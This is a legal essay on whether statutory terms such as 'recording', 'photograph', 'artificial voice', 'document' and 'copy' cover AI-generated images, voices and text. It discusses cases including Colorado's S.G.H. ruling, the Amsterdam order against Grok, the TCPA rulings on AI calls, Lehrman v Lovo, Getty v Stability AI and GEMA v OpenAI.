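In December 2023 a Colorado high school received an automated alert about a pupil's email account. Police found nude images there with the faces of three girls from the school. A detective concluded that the fourteen-year-old pupil had used generative AI to combine ordinary photographs of the girls with computer-generated body parts. Prosecutors charged him with six counts of sexual exploitation of a child, each requiring proof of "sexually exploitative material". The trial court let the case go ahead, reasoning that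 the legislature had meant to cover a person who adds simulated intimate parts to a child's real body. It also gave weight to a declaration in the statute about material "derived from" exploitation.

Colorado's Supreme Court took up the case of a boy identified as S.G.H. before trial, and Justice Samour wrote the opinion, *People of the State of Colorado, In the Interest of Juvenile* (2025). The prosecutors had focused on the conduct the statute prohibited, arguing that the boy had prepared, produced or made the images. The court answered that this conduct was a crime only if the images fell within the statute's definition of the prohibited material, and that the prosecutors' brief had not identified which part of the definition covered them.

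The court then went through the definition, which in December 2023 covered depictions of a child in explicit sexual conduct in photographs, motion pictures, videos, recordings or broadcasts of moving images, livestreams, prints, negatives, slides and "other mechanically, electronically, chemically, or digitally reproduced visual material". The court found that the images were none of the named items. Nobody contended that the boy had reproduced them mechanically, electronically or chemically, so the charges depended on "digitally reproduced". The images were digital, but the court found no evidence that anyone had reproduced them.

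The court explained in a footnote why the images were not photographs, even though they looked like them. It relied on *Merriam-Webster*, which describes photography as producing images by exposing a sensitive surface, such as film or an optical sensor, to radiant energy. This test depends on how an image is made, like the one in Britain's 1988 copyright statute. The court concluded that the images "did not originate from photographic processes". That is too sweeping, because the same footnote describes them as a mixture of computer-generated and original elements. The girls' faces came from real photographs, though the body parts that made the images explicit did not.

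"Reproduced" has several dictionary meanings, so the court looked at how the word had entered the definition. It had been there since 1979, and the legislature added "digitally" in 1998. A summary of the 1998 bill gave its aim as preventing people from distributing such images digitally. The court inferred that the legislators had copies in mind, and they were very unlikely to have been thinking of image generators. They had also used "produces" for the prohibited conduct elsewhere in the section but left it out of the definition.

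The court added that reproduction "implies fidelity to the source". In its view, the items on the list all "faithfully capture a visual image", whereas the boy had distorted and fabricated one. This reasoning confuses capturing an event, as a camera does, with capturing a picture, as a copier does. A scan of an oil painting is a faithful digital reproduction even if the painted scene never happened, so fidelity to a source does not guarantee a link to reality.

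The difference would matter if someone forwarded a generated image, because the second file would be an exact copy of the first and might seem to be "digitally reproduced". The court's account of the 1998 change suggests that the phrase would not cover that copy, because the court said the change was aimed at copies of "forbidden images", and a generated image was not itself forbidden. The court did not have to decide this, since there was no evidence that the boy had distributed anything.

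The court also left open whether the images "depict" a child in explicit sexual conduct, and whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech would have barred the charges. It treated a 2025 amendment covering computer-generated depictions as a change in the law that came too late to apply to the boy. The court ended its opinion by acknowledging that the girls would not get their day in court.

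### An *afbeelding* in Amsterdam

Article 139h of the Dutch Criminal Code took effect in 2020. It prohibits unlawfully making a sexual image of a person, and publishing one knowing that this may harm the person shown. In *Deepfake pornografie*, the legal scholar Marthe Goudsmit Samaritter (2024) notes that neither the article nor its parliamentary papers mention deepfakes. Police and others often advised victims to report defamation instead. She thinks defamation was a poor fit, because Dutch defamation law concerns accusations of immoral or illegal acts, and being shown naked is neither.

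There were earlier signs that the article applied. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government said a court in The Hague had convicted someone under it in March 2021 for making a sexual deepfake. Even so, *Strafbaarstelling van seksuele deepfakes* (Goudsmit Samaritter, Aksay and Oerlemans, 2023) described a later Amsterdam case as the first prosecution under the article for this kind of fake pornography. In that case, someone had put a woman's face over a performer's in an existing pornographic video.

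The Amsterdam District Court held on 2 November 2023 (ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2023:6923) that a deepfake falls under article 139h if a right-minded person could not, at first sight, tell it from the real thing. The wording of the statute does not include this appearance test.

Goudsmit Samaritter explains that the court could have defined an *afbeelding* as a snapshot of reality, which would have made deepfakes harder to include. She defends its decision not to do so by describing how people look at pictures. Someone who sees an acquaintance on television says "I saw you", not "I saw a representation of you". A person shown in a painting or a crude collage can say "that isn't me" and be believed, because viewers can see that someone made the image. A convincing deepfake does not give that protection. She also cites research by Clare McGlynn and colleagues, which found that victims of deepfakes and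 victims of genuine images suffer the same kinds of harm. The research covered too few deepfake victims to establish that the harm is equally severe.

The argument is persuasive for an offence about being exposed to others, and it explains why the court added a condition the noun does not contain. A painting or a cartoon is also an *afbeelding* in ordinary Dutch, so the word alone would have made the offence very wide. The "at first sight" condition narrowed it to pictures that viewers take for photographs or film. However, a skilled fake that carries a visible label or places its victim in an absurd scene might fail this test, even though the victim is just as recognisable.

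*Amendement van de leden Van der Werf en Van Nispen* (2023), an amendment by two members of parliament, proposed moving the offence to a new article among the sexual crimes and replacing *afbeelding* with *visuele weergave* (visual representation). The lower house accepted the move in July 2023, and the reformed law was due to take effect in July 2024.

### The order against Grok

In March 2026 another Amsterdam judge dealt with a case about generated nude pictures without having to interpret "recording" or "photograph". Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, had sued the companies behind the chatbot Grok and the social network X. In late December 2025, X had begun letting users edit pictures on the platform with Grok. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the following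 eleven days.

The companies said they had since made such images impossible. Offlimits showed that on 9 March it could still turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. On the same day, the companies' lawyers wrote that they categorically rejected any suggestion that Grok allowed this.

In its interim judgment, the Amsterdam District Court (2026) based the ban on generating undressed images of real people on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The man's face appeared in the video, nobody had checked whether he consented, and the parties did not dispute that Grok had processed his personal data. The judge based the ban on sexual images of children on the duty of care in Dutch civil law, under which people must not act contrary to what society considers proper, because such an image may show a child who does not exist and so may involve no personal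 data. The companies objected that users made the images and Grok was only their tool, but the judge found that this did not prevent an injunction, since xAI, which develops Grok, controls what the system can do.

The Amsterdam District Court prohibited xAI from using functions that undress people to generate or distribute sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It barred Grok from X for as long as the breaches continued, and set penalties of €100,000 a day for each company, up to €10 million. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, describes the failed safeguards in terms of both the GDPR and the Criminal Code, but the judge relied on the GDPR and civil law. Criminal law was relevant to the second ban, which covers images that count as child pornography under Dutch law.

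By relying on personal data, the judge could link the image to reality in a different way from the one the Canadian courts looked for. It was enough that the man's real face had gone into the system and appeared in the output, so the judge did not have to ask whether he had ever undressed in front of a camera. That reasoning easily covers Anna's nudified photograph. It is harder to apply to the picture generated from her name, because nobody supplied a photograph of her, and that situation did not arise on the evidence in the Grok case.

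### How much does the noun explain?

The results of the criminal cases follow the noun quite closely.

| Ruling | Key words | What a camera had registered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, 2021 | "visual recording" | The person shown, live | Covered |
| Ontario, 2025 | "visual recording" in which "the person is nude" | The woman's head | Not covered |
| Nova Scotia, 2026 | "visual recording" | The women, clothed | Not covered |
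| Colorado, 2025 | "photograph", "digitally reproduced" | The girls, clothed | Not covered |
| Amsterdam, 2023 | *afbeelding* | The woman's face and another person's body | Covered if convincing |

The fakes fell outside the offence where the statutory noun implied a camera or a copy, but could fall within it where the noun meant any image. The purpose of the offences explains the split less well, because those applied in Nova Scotia and Amsterdam were both aimed at people who share sexual images without consent. Caution about criminal liability doesn't explain it as well either, since both cases were prosecutions.

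The age of the statutes is a more serious rival explanation. Colorado's words dated from 1979 and 1998 and Canada's from 2014, before anyone was making deepfakes. The Dutch article took effect in 2020, more than two years after the name "deepfakes" first appeared on Reddit, so a Dutch defendant could not easily claim that parliament could not have foreseen the technology. But a legislature that knew about deepfakes and did not mention them might have meant to leave them out, so the date does not clearly favour either side.

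Whether a statute covers a generated nude also depends on the words around the noun. Colorado's definition contained "depicts", which on its own might have covered a convincing fake, but the word applied only to material already on the list, so the court never reached that question. In Canada, Justice Puddington's objection about whose body it was could have survived if Parliament had only replaced "recording" with "representation" and kept "is nude" and "her breasts". The 2026 amendment, as Marck quotes it, changed both the noun and the verb, and now covers a visual representation of a person "who is depicted as nude".

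Even when a statute uses the word "depict", the outcome can depend on how the image was made. British Columbia's civil statute protects a person who "is or is depicted" in an intimate image, whether or not anyone could identify her. In *AQ v BW* (2025), a close-up photograph of a woman's groin and thigh counted because it was in fact of her, though nothing in it showed who she was. In *MN v OP*, decided the same year, a woman complained of a threat to share an image that she had at first believed was of her but later traced to an adult video of somebody else. The image did not look like her, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal had trouble finding that it depicted her at all. The Tribunal asked whether a reasonable observer could take the person in the image for her and, according to Marck, relied partly on the fact that nobody had altered the image to resemble her.

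## Is a synthetic voice an "artificial voice", a recording or a person's voice?

Suppose someone clones Anna's voice. Voice-cloning software can use a short sample of her speech to read out any script in a voice that her friends would take for hers. Three American statutes contain words that might cover the result. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts phone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", federal copyright law protects a "sound recording", and New York's Civil Rights Law protects a living person's "voice" from commercial use.

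In the Canadian and Colorado nude-image cases, the accused benefited because no camera had captured the naked body. Under the 1991 Act, by contrast, the absence of a real speaker counts against the caller, because it is the reason the call is restricted.

### "Artificial or prerecorded"

The Act makes it unlawful to call a mobile phone or a home line using an artificial or prerecorded voice without the called person's prior express consent, with some exceptions. Congress had found that people considered automated calls a nuisance and an invasion of privacy. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly.

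Like "recording", "prerecorded" implies that sound has been captured. A conversational AI system composes its answer and generates the sound after the person on the line has spoken, so it is not playing a recording. The Act therefore covers it only if its voice is "artificial".

An "artificial voice" need not come from a human throat, because "artificial" changes the noun it modifies, as it does in "artificial flower". In *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the ordinary meaning of "voice" in 1991 was sound from the human larynx. But the court used that definition only to show that a voice must be audible. The plaintiff had argued that written text messages were a "voice" in the sense in which a party can be the voice of the workers. A California district court had already rejected a similar claim about an AI chatbot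 that texted people about jobs, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Court Finds Text Messages From a Chatbot Do Not Constitute a* (2022).

Speech synthesisers were familiar in 1991, when Stephen Hawking had been using one for several years, so a textualist can apply "artificial voice" to AI speech without stretching its meaning. A company that uses conversational AI would do better to argue from the Act's purpose. The Senate committee behind the Act complained that automated calls could interact only in preprogrammed ways and did not let the caller feel the other person's frustration. Conversational AI has largely removed the first problem, but there is still no human caller to feel the frustration, and Congress wrote no exception for conversational systems.

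The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, settled the point for its own purposes in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a declaratory ruling released on 8 February 2024. It concluded that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act covers current AI technologies that resemble human voices, so callers who use them need consent. Troutman Pepper Locke (2024), a law firm, quotes the FCC's statement that the Act allows no "carve out" for technology offered as the equivalent of a live agent.

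The FCC gave more than one reason for calling such voices artificial. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*, it had said in 2023 that voice cloning "artificially simulates a human voice", and in the ruling it relied on the fact that a person is not speaking. Both reasons make a conversational AI's voice artificial. They give different answers when a call-centre worker talks live through software that changes her accent or makes her sound like Anna. A person is speaking but the listener hears a simulated voice, so the call, like a nudified photograph, is only partly linked to a real person.

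### What courts owe the FCC

Many federal trial judges treated FCC rulings on the Act as binding until the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* in June 2025. The case was about unwanted faxes, and the Ninth Circuit had held that the district court had to follow a 2019 FCC order that depended on the kind of equipment that received them. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It told district courts to interpret the Act under ordinary principles, "affording appropriate respect to the agency's interpretation", in a passage quoted by Kilpatrick's *TCPA* (2025), a law-firm note.

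A judge may now decide that the FCC was wrong about AI voices. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025), a commentary for companies that make AI calls, still advised them to keep getting consent. That seems sound, since the statute's text supports the FCC's conclusion even if courts don't defer to the agency.

No court appears to have decided, with both sides arguing the point, whether an AI voice is "artificial" under the Act. The closest case involved a clone of President Biden's voice. In January 2024 Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had an associate generate a message urging New Hampshire Democrats to "save" their votes for November instead of voting in the primary. The message went to voters in at least 9,581 calls two days before the primary. The League of Women Voters and three recipients sued Kramer and the companies that had helped send it.

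The companies asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that they had not "initiated" the calls and that political calls to landlines were exempt. In March 2025, Judge McAuliffe of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*. His ruling came three months before *McLaughlin* and relied heavily on FCC interpretations of "initiate". He mentioned the FCC's view of AI voices only in a footnote, because the companies had not disputed it. Disputing it would have helped them little, since the message was an audio file made two days before the calls and probably counted as prerecorded anyway.

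Kramer never appeared in the case, and in October 2025 a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended holding him liable by default, without discussing the word "artificial". In November the court awarded the three voters a total of $22,500. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Kramer, whom a jury had acquitted of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, said he would not pay. A defendant who defaults concedes the facts alleged, so the judgment is weak authority on the meaning of any word in the Act.

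Other rulings deal with proof. In *Blair v. Assurance IQ*, described in Manatt's *Timing, Content and 'Unnatural' Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive*, the plaintiff said that the voice on the phone had sounded "unnaturally perfect". Judge Evanson let the claim continue, finding this enough to infer, at an early stage, that the voice was artificial or prerecorded. The Act's test is how the voice was produced, but a person who answers the phone usually has only the sound to go on. As synthetic voices get better at hesitating and breathing, people will have such evidence less often, although the legal test stays the same. TCPAWorld's *NO ROBOTS, NO MERCY* (2026) reports a ruling that a caller's own live voice was neither artificial nor prerecorded, even though the caller used a power-dialling platform.

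A contested ruling may come from Texas, where plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in 2026 over AI-generated calls seeking clients for injury lawyers, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*. The FCC may change the rules first. In 2024 it proposed a definition of "AI-generated call", and that September it sought comments on a petition from the advocacy group Club for Growth. The petition would allow political calls to mobile phones without consent, including calls in an AI-generated voice. Rouzer (2026) objected to it in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*.

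### When the voice has to be used

An artificial or prerecorded voice does not always make a call unlawful. In October 2020 the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard a text message with a video of Ivanka Trump. The video downloaded automatically but played only if he tapped it. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges accepted that the text was a "call" and that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice. They still rejected his claim because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act prohibits making or initiating a call *using* such a voice, which they read as covering only how a call begins.

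The majority gave the example of a live caller who asks whether the other person would mind hearing a recorded message. It also said that if any use during a call counted, a business could break the law by putting someone on hold with recorded music, but only if the music had vocals. Judge Rawlinson, dissenting, replied that the majority had rewritten "make any call" as "begin any call". She said the video arrived with the text and was part of the call, and she thought courts should not narrow a consumer protection statute by adding words to it. *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting Howard, criticizes the decision.

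The ruling matters more for conversational AI than for videos. If software speaks first, the call begins with its voice. If a human says hello and then hands over to software, the call seems to fall outside the prohibition, at least in the Ninth Circuit. An Illinois district court reached a similar result about a recording that a caller introduced partway through (Burr & Forman, *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call Does Not*). The majority's example is persuasive because its live caller asks permission, but the majority's reading of the text does not require that. When a human greets someone and passes them straight to a machine, that person suffers much of the nuisance that Congress described.

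### A textualist court and the word "call"

*Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, decided on 14 July 2026 by the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, is a clear example of textualist method. Blackstone had sent people marketing texts about home sleep tests, and the recipients alleged that the texts continued after they replied "STOP" or joined the national do-not-call list. They sued under section 227(c)(5) of the Act, which lets a person sue after receiving "more than one telephone call" in twelve months in breach of the do-not-call rules.

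All three judges held that a text message is not a telephone call. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), they started from what the words meant to the public when Congress passed the Act. Kirkland & Ellis' *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Calls"* (2026) reports that dictionaries of the time defined a call by sound, and that nobody sent a text message until 1992, a year after the Act passed.

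Courts can agree to apply the 1991 meaning and still reach different results. In January 2026 a Texas judge also looked for the ordinary meaning at enactment, found a broad definition of "call" from 1990, and held that texts were telephone calls under the same section, as JD Supra's *Texts Are Calls Again* describes. The Ninth Circuit in *Howard* used a 1981 dictionary that defined calling someone as communicating or trying to communicate by telephone, and added that a buzzing text disturbs people much as a ringing phone does. The courts disagreed about how abstractly to state the old meaning, as judges also did over piano rolls. The Seventh Circuit's ruling concerns only one right to sue, and WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) considers what it leaves open elsewhere in the Act.

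The same method would probably help someone suing over an AI voice. An AI phone call has sound, which the text messages lacked, and "artificial voice" described synthetic speech in 1991 as it does now. But after *Steidinger*, a chatbot's marketing texts give no right to sue under section 227(c)(5) in the Seventh Circuit, and by the reasoning in *Trim* they do not use a voice either.

### A sound recording and its imitation

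Under copyright law, whether a new recording infringes the copyright in an earlier sound recording depends on where its sounds came from. A sound recording is a work that results from the "fixation" of a series of sounds, meaning their storage in a lasting form. Under section 114(b) of the copyright statute, the owner can stop others from reproducing or remixing the "actual sounds fixed in the recording", but not from making a new recording that consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds, even if those sounds imitate the original. When Congress enacted the provision in 1976, a House committee explained that a performer could lawfully try to copy another's performance as exactly as possible.

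Whether a record company's right applies depends almost entirely on whether the new sounds were copied from its recording. The right applies if a producer copies two lines from Anna's record, but not if he hires a mimic, however good. A song generated in Anna's cloned voice is like the mimic's version, because the software produces new sounds and need not replay old ones. The company that owns her recordings therefore has no claim over the new song just because it sounds like her, although whoever owns the tune and lyrics may have one if the software used those.

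The word "independent" in section 114(b) describes the fixation, and the sounds in the new file were first fixed there. The record company might reply that a clone is not independent because the software was trained on her recordings, while a human mimic only listened to them. That argument is stronger where a model reproduces a stretch of its training audio almost intact, because the result may then contain actual sounds from the recording. Copying recordings to train the model is a separate act, and section 114(b) does not excuse it.

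### Whose voice is a clone?

Judge Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan decided *Lehrman v. Lovo* on 10 July 2025. The same facts raised both the copyright question and the question under New York law. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr. They alleged that the clients had promised to use the recordings only for limited purposes, such as academic research, and that Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software, had turned the recordings into synthetic voices and marketed them under invented names.

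The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he assumed the allegations were true. He dismissed the copyright claim over the cloned output because section 114(b) permits imitation. He also dismissed the actors' federal trademark claims and their claim over training, which they had not explained in enough detail. A copyright claim over the alleged use of original recordings survived, as did claims for breach of contract and under New York's consumer protection law.

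The actors' claim under the Civil Rights Law also survived. Section 51 lets a living person sue over the unauthorised use of their "name, portrait, picture or voice" for advertising or trade, and Judge Oetken accepted that a clone could count as the actor's voice. New York's highest court had similarly held in *Lohan v. Take-Two* (2018) that a computer-generated video game character could be a "portrait" of a real person, though it found that the character in question did not resemble the actress Lindsay Lohan closely enough.

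Section 50-f, a newer part of the same law, is weak evidence that "voice" in section 51 excludes clones of living people's voices. It expressly mentions digital replicas but protects only performers who have died, so a defendant can argue that the legislature knew how to cover clones and did not do so for the living. But section 50-f created a new right that lasts after death, and the legislature had to spell out what that right covered regardless of what "voice" already meant in section 51.

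Courts can read "voice" more narrowly, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Midler v. Ford* (1988). An advertising agency had hired one of Bette Midler's former backing singers to imitate her in a car commercial. California's statute also protected a person's "voice", but the court held that it did not apply because the voice in the commercial was the imitator's. Midler won only because the court recognised a judge-made claim for imitating a distinctive voice.

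The imitator in *Midler* had a voice of her own, but a clone has no other human speaker whose voice it could be. It is therefore easier to call the clone Anna's voice, especially when the software worked from recordings of the person it imitates, as the actors alleged against Lovo. A voice designed to resemble Anna's without any recording of her would be harder to classify under section 51, but not under a statute like Tennessee's, which defines "voice" to include a simulation.

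## When is generated material a "document" or a "copy"?

The word "document" is much easier to apply to generated text than "recording", because legislatures usually define a document by what it holds. For English civil cases, the Civil Evidence Act 1995 defines a document as anything in which information is recorded. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 covers "any document, whether of a formal or informal character", as well as any disc, tape or other device on which information is "recorded or stored". A chatbot's letter meets both definitions once somebody prints or saves it. "Recorded" here means only that something holds the information, so a device does not have to have captured an event.

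A generated letter can count as a document without being true, and a court may still have to decide whether it can rely on the letter as proof of what it states. Lawyers seldom need to argue about whether generated text is a document. They argue instead about its origin, which forgery law already depends on.

### Forgery and false origin

Under the 1981 Act, a person commits forgery by making a "false instrument" and intending that somebody will accept it as genuine and act on it to their own or another person's prejudice. An "instrument" is any of the documents and devices just described. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Forgery and Counterfeiting*, a false instrument must "tell a lie about itself", so an untrue statement in a document is not enough to make the document a forgery. If Anna falsely writes to her employer that she has flu, she has lied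 but has not made a false instrument. She does make one if she writes the letter in her doctor's name, even if she really is ill.

Section 9 of the Act lists the ways in which an instrument can be false. It may purport to come from a person who did not make or authorise it, or to have been made at a time or place, or in circumstances, where it was not. It is also false if it purports to come from an existing person but that person "did not in fact exist", which matters for generative AI because it readily produces plausible names. If Anna asks a chatbot for a sick note and it invents a doctor, the note is as false as one written in her own doctor's name without authorisation.

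Using a chatbot does not in itself make a document false. If a chatbot drafts a letter and Anna sends it in her own name, the letter purports to come from her, and it does. Section 9 also contains the phrase "in the terms in which it is made", but if that phrase made Anna's letter false because she did not draft it, the same would be true of every letter that a secretary drafts for a manager.

Generated pictures fit the law of forgery less well. In a 1973 report, the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, said that forgery law needed to protect only documents that convey two messages. A cheque, for example, conveys that it is a cheque and that the bank should pay a certain sum. *Forgery and related offences*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, applies this idea to include letters, wills and cheques but exclude paintings, even those with a false artist's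 signature. On that view, a generated street scene showing Anna is closer to a painting than to a cheque.

Generated audio has a better chance of qualifying, because the Act expressly mentions tapes and sound tracks. A fake recording of a phone call must also be "false", and a line of cases about the circumstances in which documents are made suggests that it is. In *R v Donnelly* (1984), the Court of Appeal held that a certificate valuing jewellery that did not exist was a false instrument. Judges later disagreed about how far this went, and in a decision reported in 2001 the court limited the rule to documents that nobody can properly make unless certain circumstances exist. The certificate fits that rule because a jeweller cannot value jewellery that does not exist. A fake recording seems to fit it too, because nobody can record a conversation that never took place, although none of the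 judges in these cases had to consider generated audio.

### A password held for a moment

The limit set by the words "recorded or stored" emerged from an early hacking case. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used other people's identification numbers and passwords to get into Prestel, British Telecom's computer information service. There was no hacking offence then, so prosecutors charged them with forgery.

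The prosecutors then had to identify the false instrument, and they did so only when the trial judge asked them at the close of their case. They relied on the part of the Prestel computer that held a number and password, perhaps for a fraction of a second, while the machine checked them and before it cleared them. The jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. It pointed out that, on the prosecution's theory, the same part of the computer seemed to be both the forged instrument and the machine that the forgery deceived.

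The House of Lords, in *Regina v Stephen William Gold and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), agreed that there was no forgery. Lord Brandon gave "recorded" and "stored" their ordinary meaning of keeping something for an appreciable time so that it could be retrieved later. The Ontario Court of Appeal took almost the opposite view of "recording" in the FaceTime case. On Lord Brandon's reading, a saved chatbot reply becomes an instrument, but one that disappears from the screen may never become one.

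Months before the Lords ruled, an MP asked whether the government would amend the definition of "instrument" to cover hacking, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament. Parliament instead passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which made it an offence to seek unauthorised access to programs or data, so prosecutors no longer had to find a false instrument. The courts soon had to interpret the new wording too. LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.1 of 1991)* (1992) reports a ruling that the offence covers direct use of the target machine as well as using one computer to break into another.

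### OnlyFake

Yurii Nazarenko ran a website called OnlyFake that sold pictures of fake identity documents. Customers chose a type of document, such as a driving licence from any US state or a passport from one of dozens of countries, and paid in cryptocurrency. They could also choose whether the picture looked like a scan or like a photograph of a document lying on a table. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept such pictures as proof of identity. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers generated at least 10,000 fakes between about 2021 and 2024.

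In February 2026 Nazarenko pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that the judge decided the year Nazarenko had already spent in custody was enough.

The federal statute on identity documents considers both a document's origin and its appearance. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1028*, the 15-year maximum applies to producing or transferring, among other things, a false identification document that "is or appears to be" issued under the authority of the United States. In one case, a jury convicted Richard Jaensch over a card that identified him as a diplomat and seemed official. Judge Wynn of the federal appeals court recounts that Jaensch had used the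 card for years and had shown it to court staff. The apparent issuer must be a government, however. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1506*, an archived guide for prosecutors, says that the section does not cover bank cards or identity cards from private schools. The section therefore covers a generated passport but not an equally convincing generated bank card.

The Justice Department's announcement does not mention AI, and the offence did not depend on it, because the passports had no real issuer however they were made. In an interview for Cox (2026), *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, Nazarenko described editing passport scans by hand, sometimes spending a week on one document. He then made templates, built a website that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI once it became widely available.

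Because he pleaded guilty, no judge had to rule on whether a picture of a passport that never existed is an identification document. A defendant could argue that such a file purports only to be a photograph of a passport. In England that argument would probably fail, because the file would then falsely purport to have been made by photographing a real passport. It would not help the defendant that only software had checked the picture, because under the 1981 Act inducing a machine to respond to an instrument as genuine counts as inducing a person to accept it.

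### Does a model contain what it learned from?

Copyright law also raises the question of origin, since a copy has to come from the work it copies. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty had to abandon its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because the training took place outside the UK. It still relied on sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which restrict importing and dealing in an article that is an "infringing copy".

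Under section 27, an article is an infringing copy if "its making constituted an infringement" or, for an imported article, if making it in the UK would have been an infringement. Getty argued that the model met this definition because Stability had copied Getty's photographs to train it, so making it in the UK would have been an infringement even if none of the photographs remained in it. Getty cited *Sony v Ball* (2004), in which Mr Justice Laddie held that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held Sony's data. He wrote that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made".

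In the judgment published by the National Archives, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy". The chip in *Sony* had held a copy for a moment, but Stable Diffusion had never held one. She reasoned that legislators seldom choose a defined phrase arbitrarily, so the word "copy" still limits what "infringing copy" can mean. Elsewhere the Act explains copying as reproducing a work in a material form, which includes storing it electronically. She concluded that a model is not a copy merely because the process of making it involved copies.

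The judge relied on evidence about training that both sides' experts agreed on. Each image affects the weights only slightly, and its effect competes with those of the other images. A network can still memorise particular images, mainly when the training data contain many duplicates of them. But Getty did not contend that the model contained any of the photographs in the case, and there was no evidence that it had memorised them.

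GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over nine German song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025, a week after the *Getty* judgment. It compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and, as PwC's *LG München* explains, ruled out chance because the texts were too long and complex. It concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters in a reproducible form. EU law protects authors against reproduction by any means and in any form, so it did not matter that the model held the lyrics only as probability values.

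On this reasoning, OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics twice, once in the model and again in the chatbot's answers. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them, covered the preparation of training data but not the training itself. The court also held that users who typed simple prompts did not take over OpenAI's responsibility for the answers, according to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the court rejected one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

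The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because both depended on whether the model contained the work, and only GEMA had proof that it did. Smith called the weights purely the product of patterns and features learned in training, while the Munich court treated a pattern precise enough to yield the lyrics as a reproduction. But Smith was describing a model that had not been shown to contain any of the disputed works, and she had already read "any medium" broadly enough to include cloud storage. An English claimant with evidence like GEMA's would have a good argument that the model stores the work.

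The Munich reasoning is closer to Justice Holmes's view in the piano-roll case than to the Court's, because the test is whether the work can be retrieved, not whether a person can read it in its stored form. Lyrics in a compressed file are also unreadable, yet hardly anyone would deny that the file contains them. If a chatbot reproduces a whole song without looking up the words online, that is strong evidence that the model stores them, but a single line that another songwriter might have written is weak evidence.

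Neither ruling is final. In December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", on which she said "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". No court had previously considered the question for an AI model. The German case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The first court saw no need to ask the EU Court of Justice for guidance, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025). The appeal judges may therefore be the first to consider a referral.

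### A conversation with a chatbot

How a generated document came to be written can also matter. In 2025 Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned that he was the target of a criminal investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on what he might argue in his defence. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. He had shared their contents with his lawyers, who said that the prosecution was not entitled to read them.

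In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, nobody disputed that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were documents. The dispute was over whether they were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled against Heppner in February. Claude is not a lawyer, and the judge thought that privilege requires a "trusting human relationship" with a professional who owes duties to the client. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and to disclose them to others, including government regulators.

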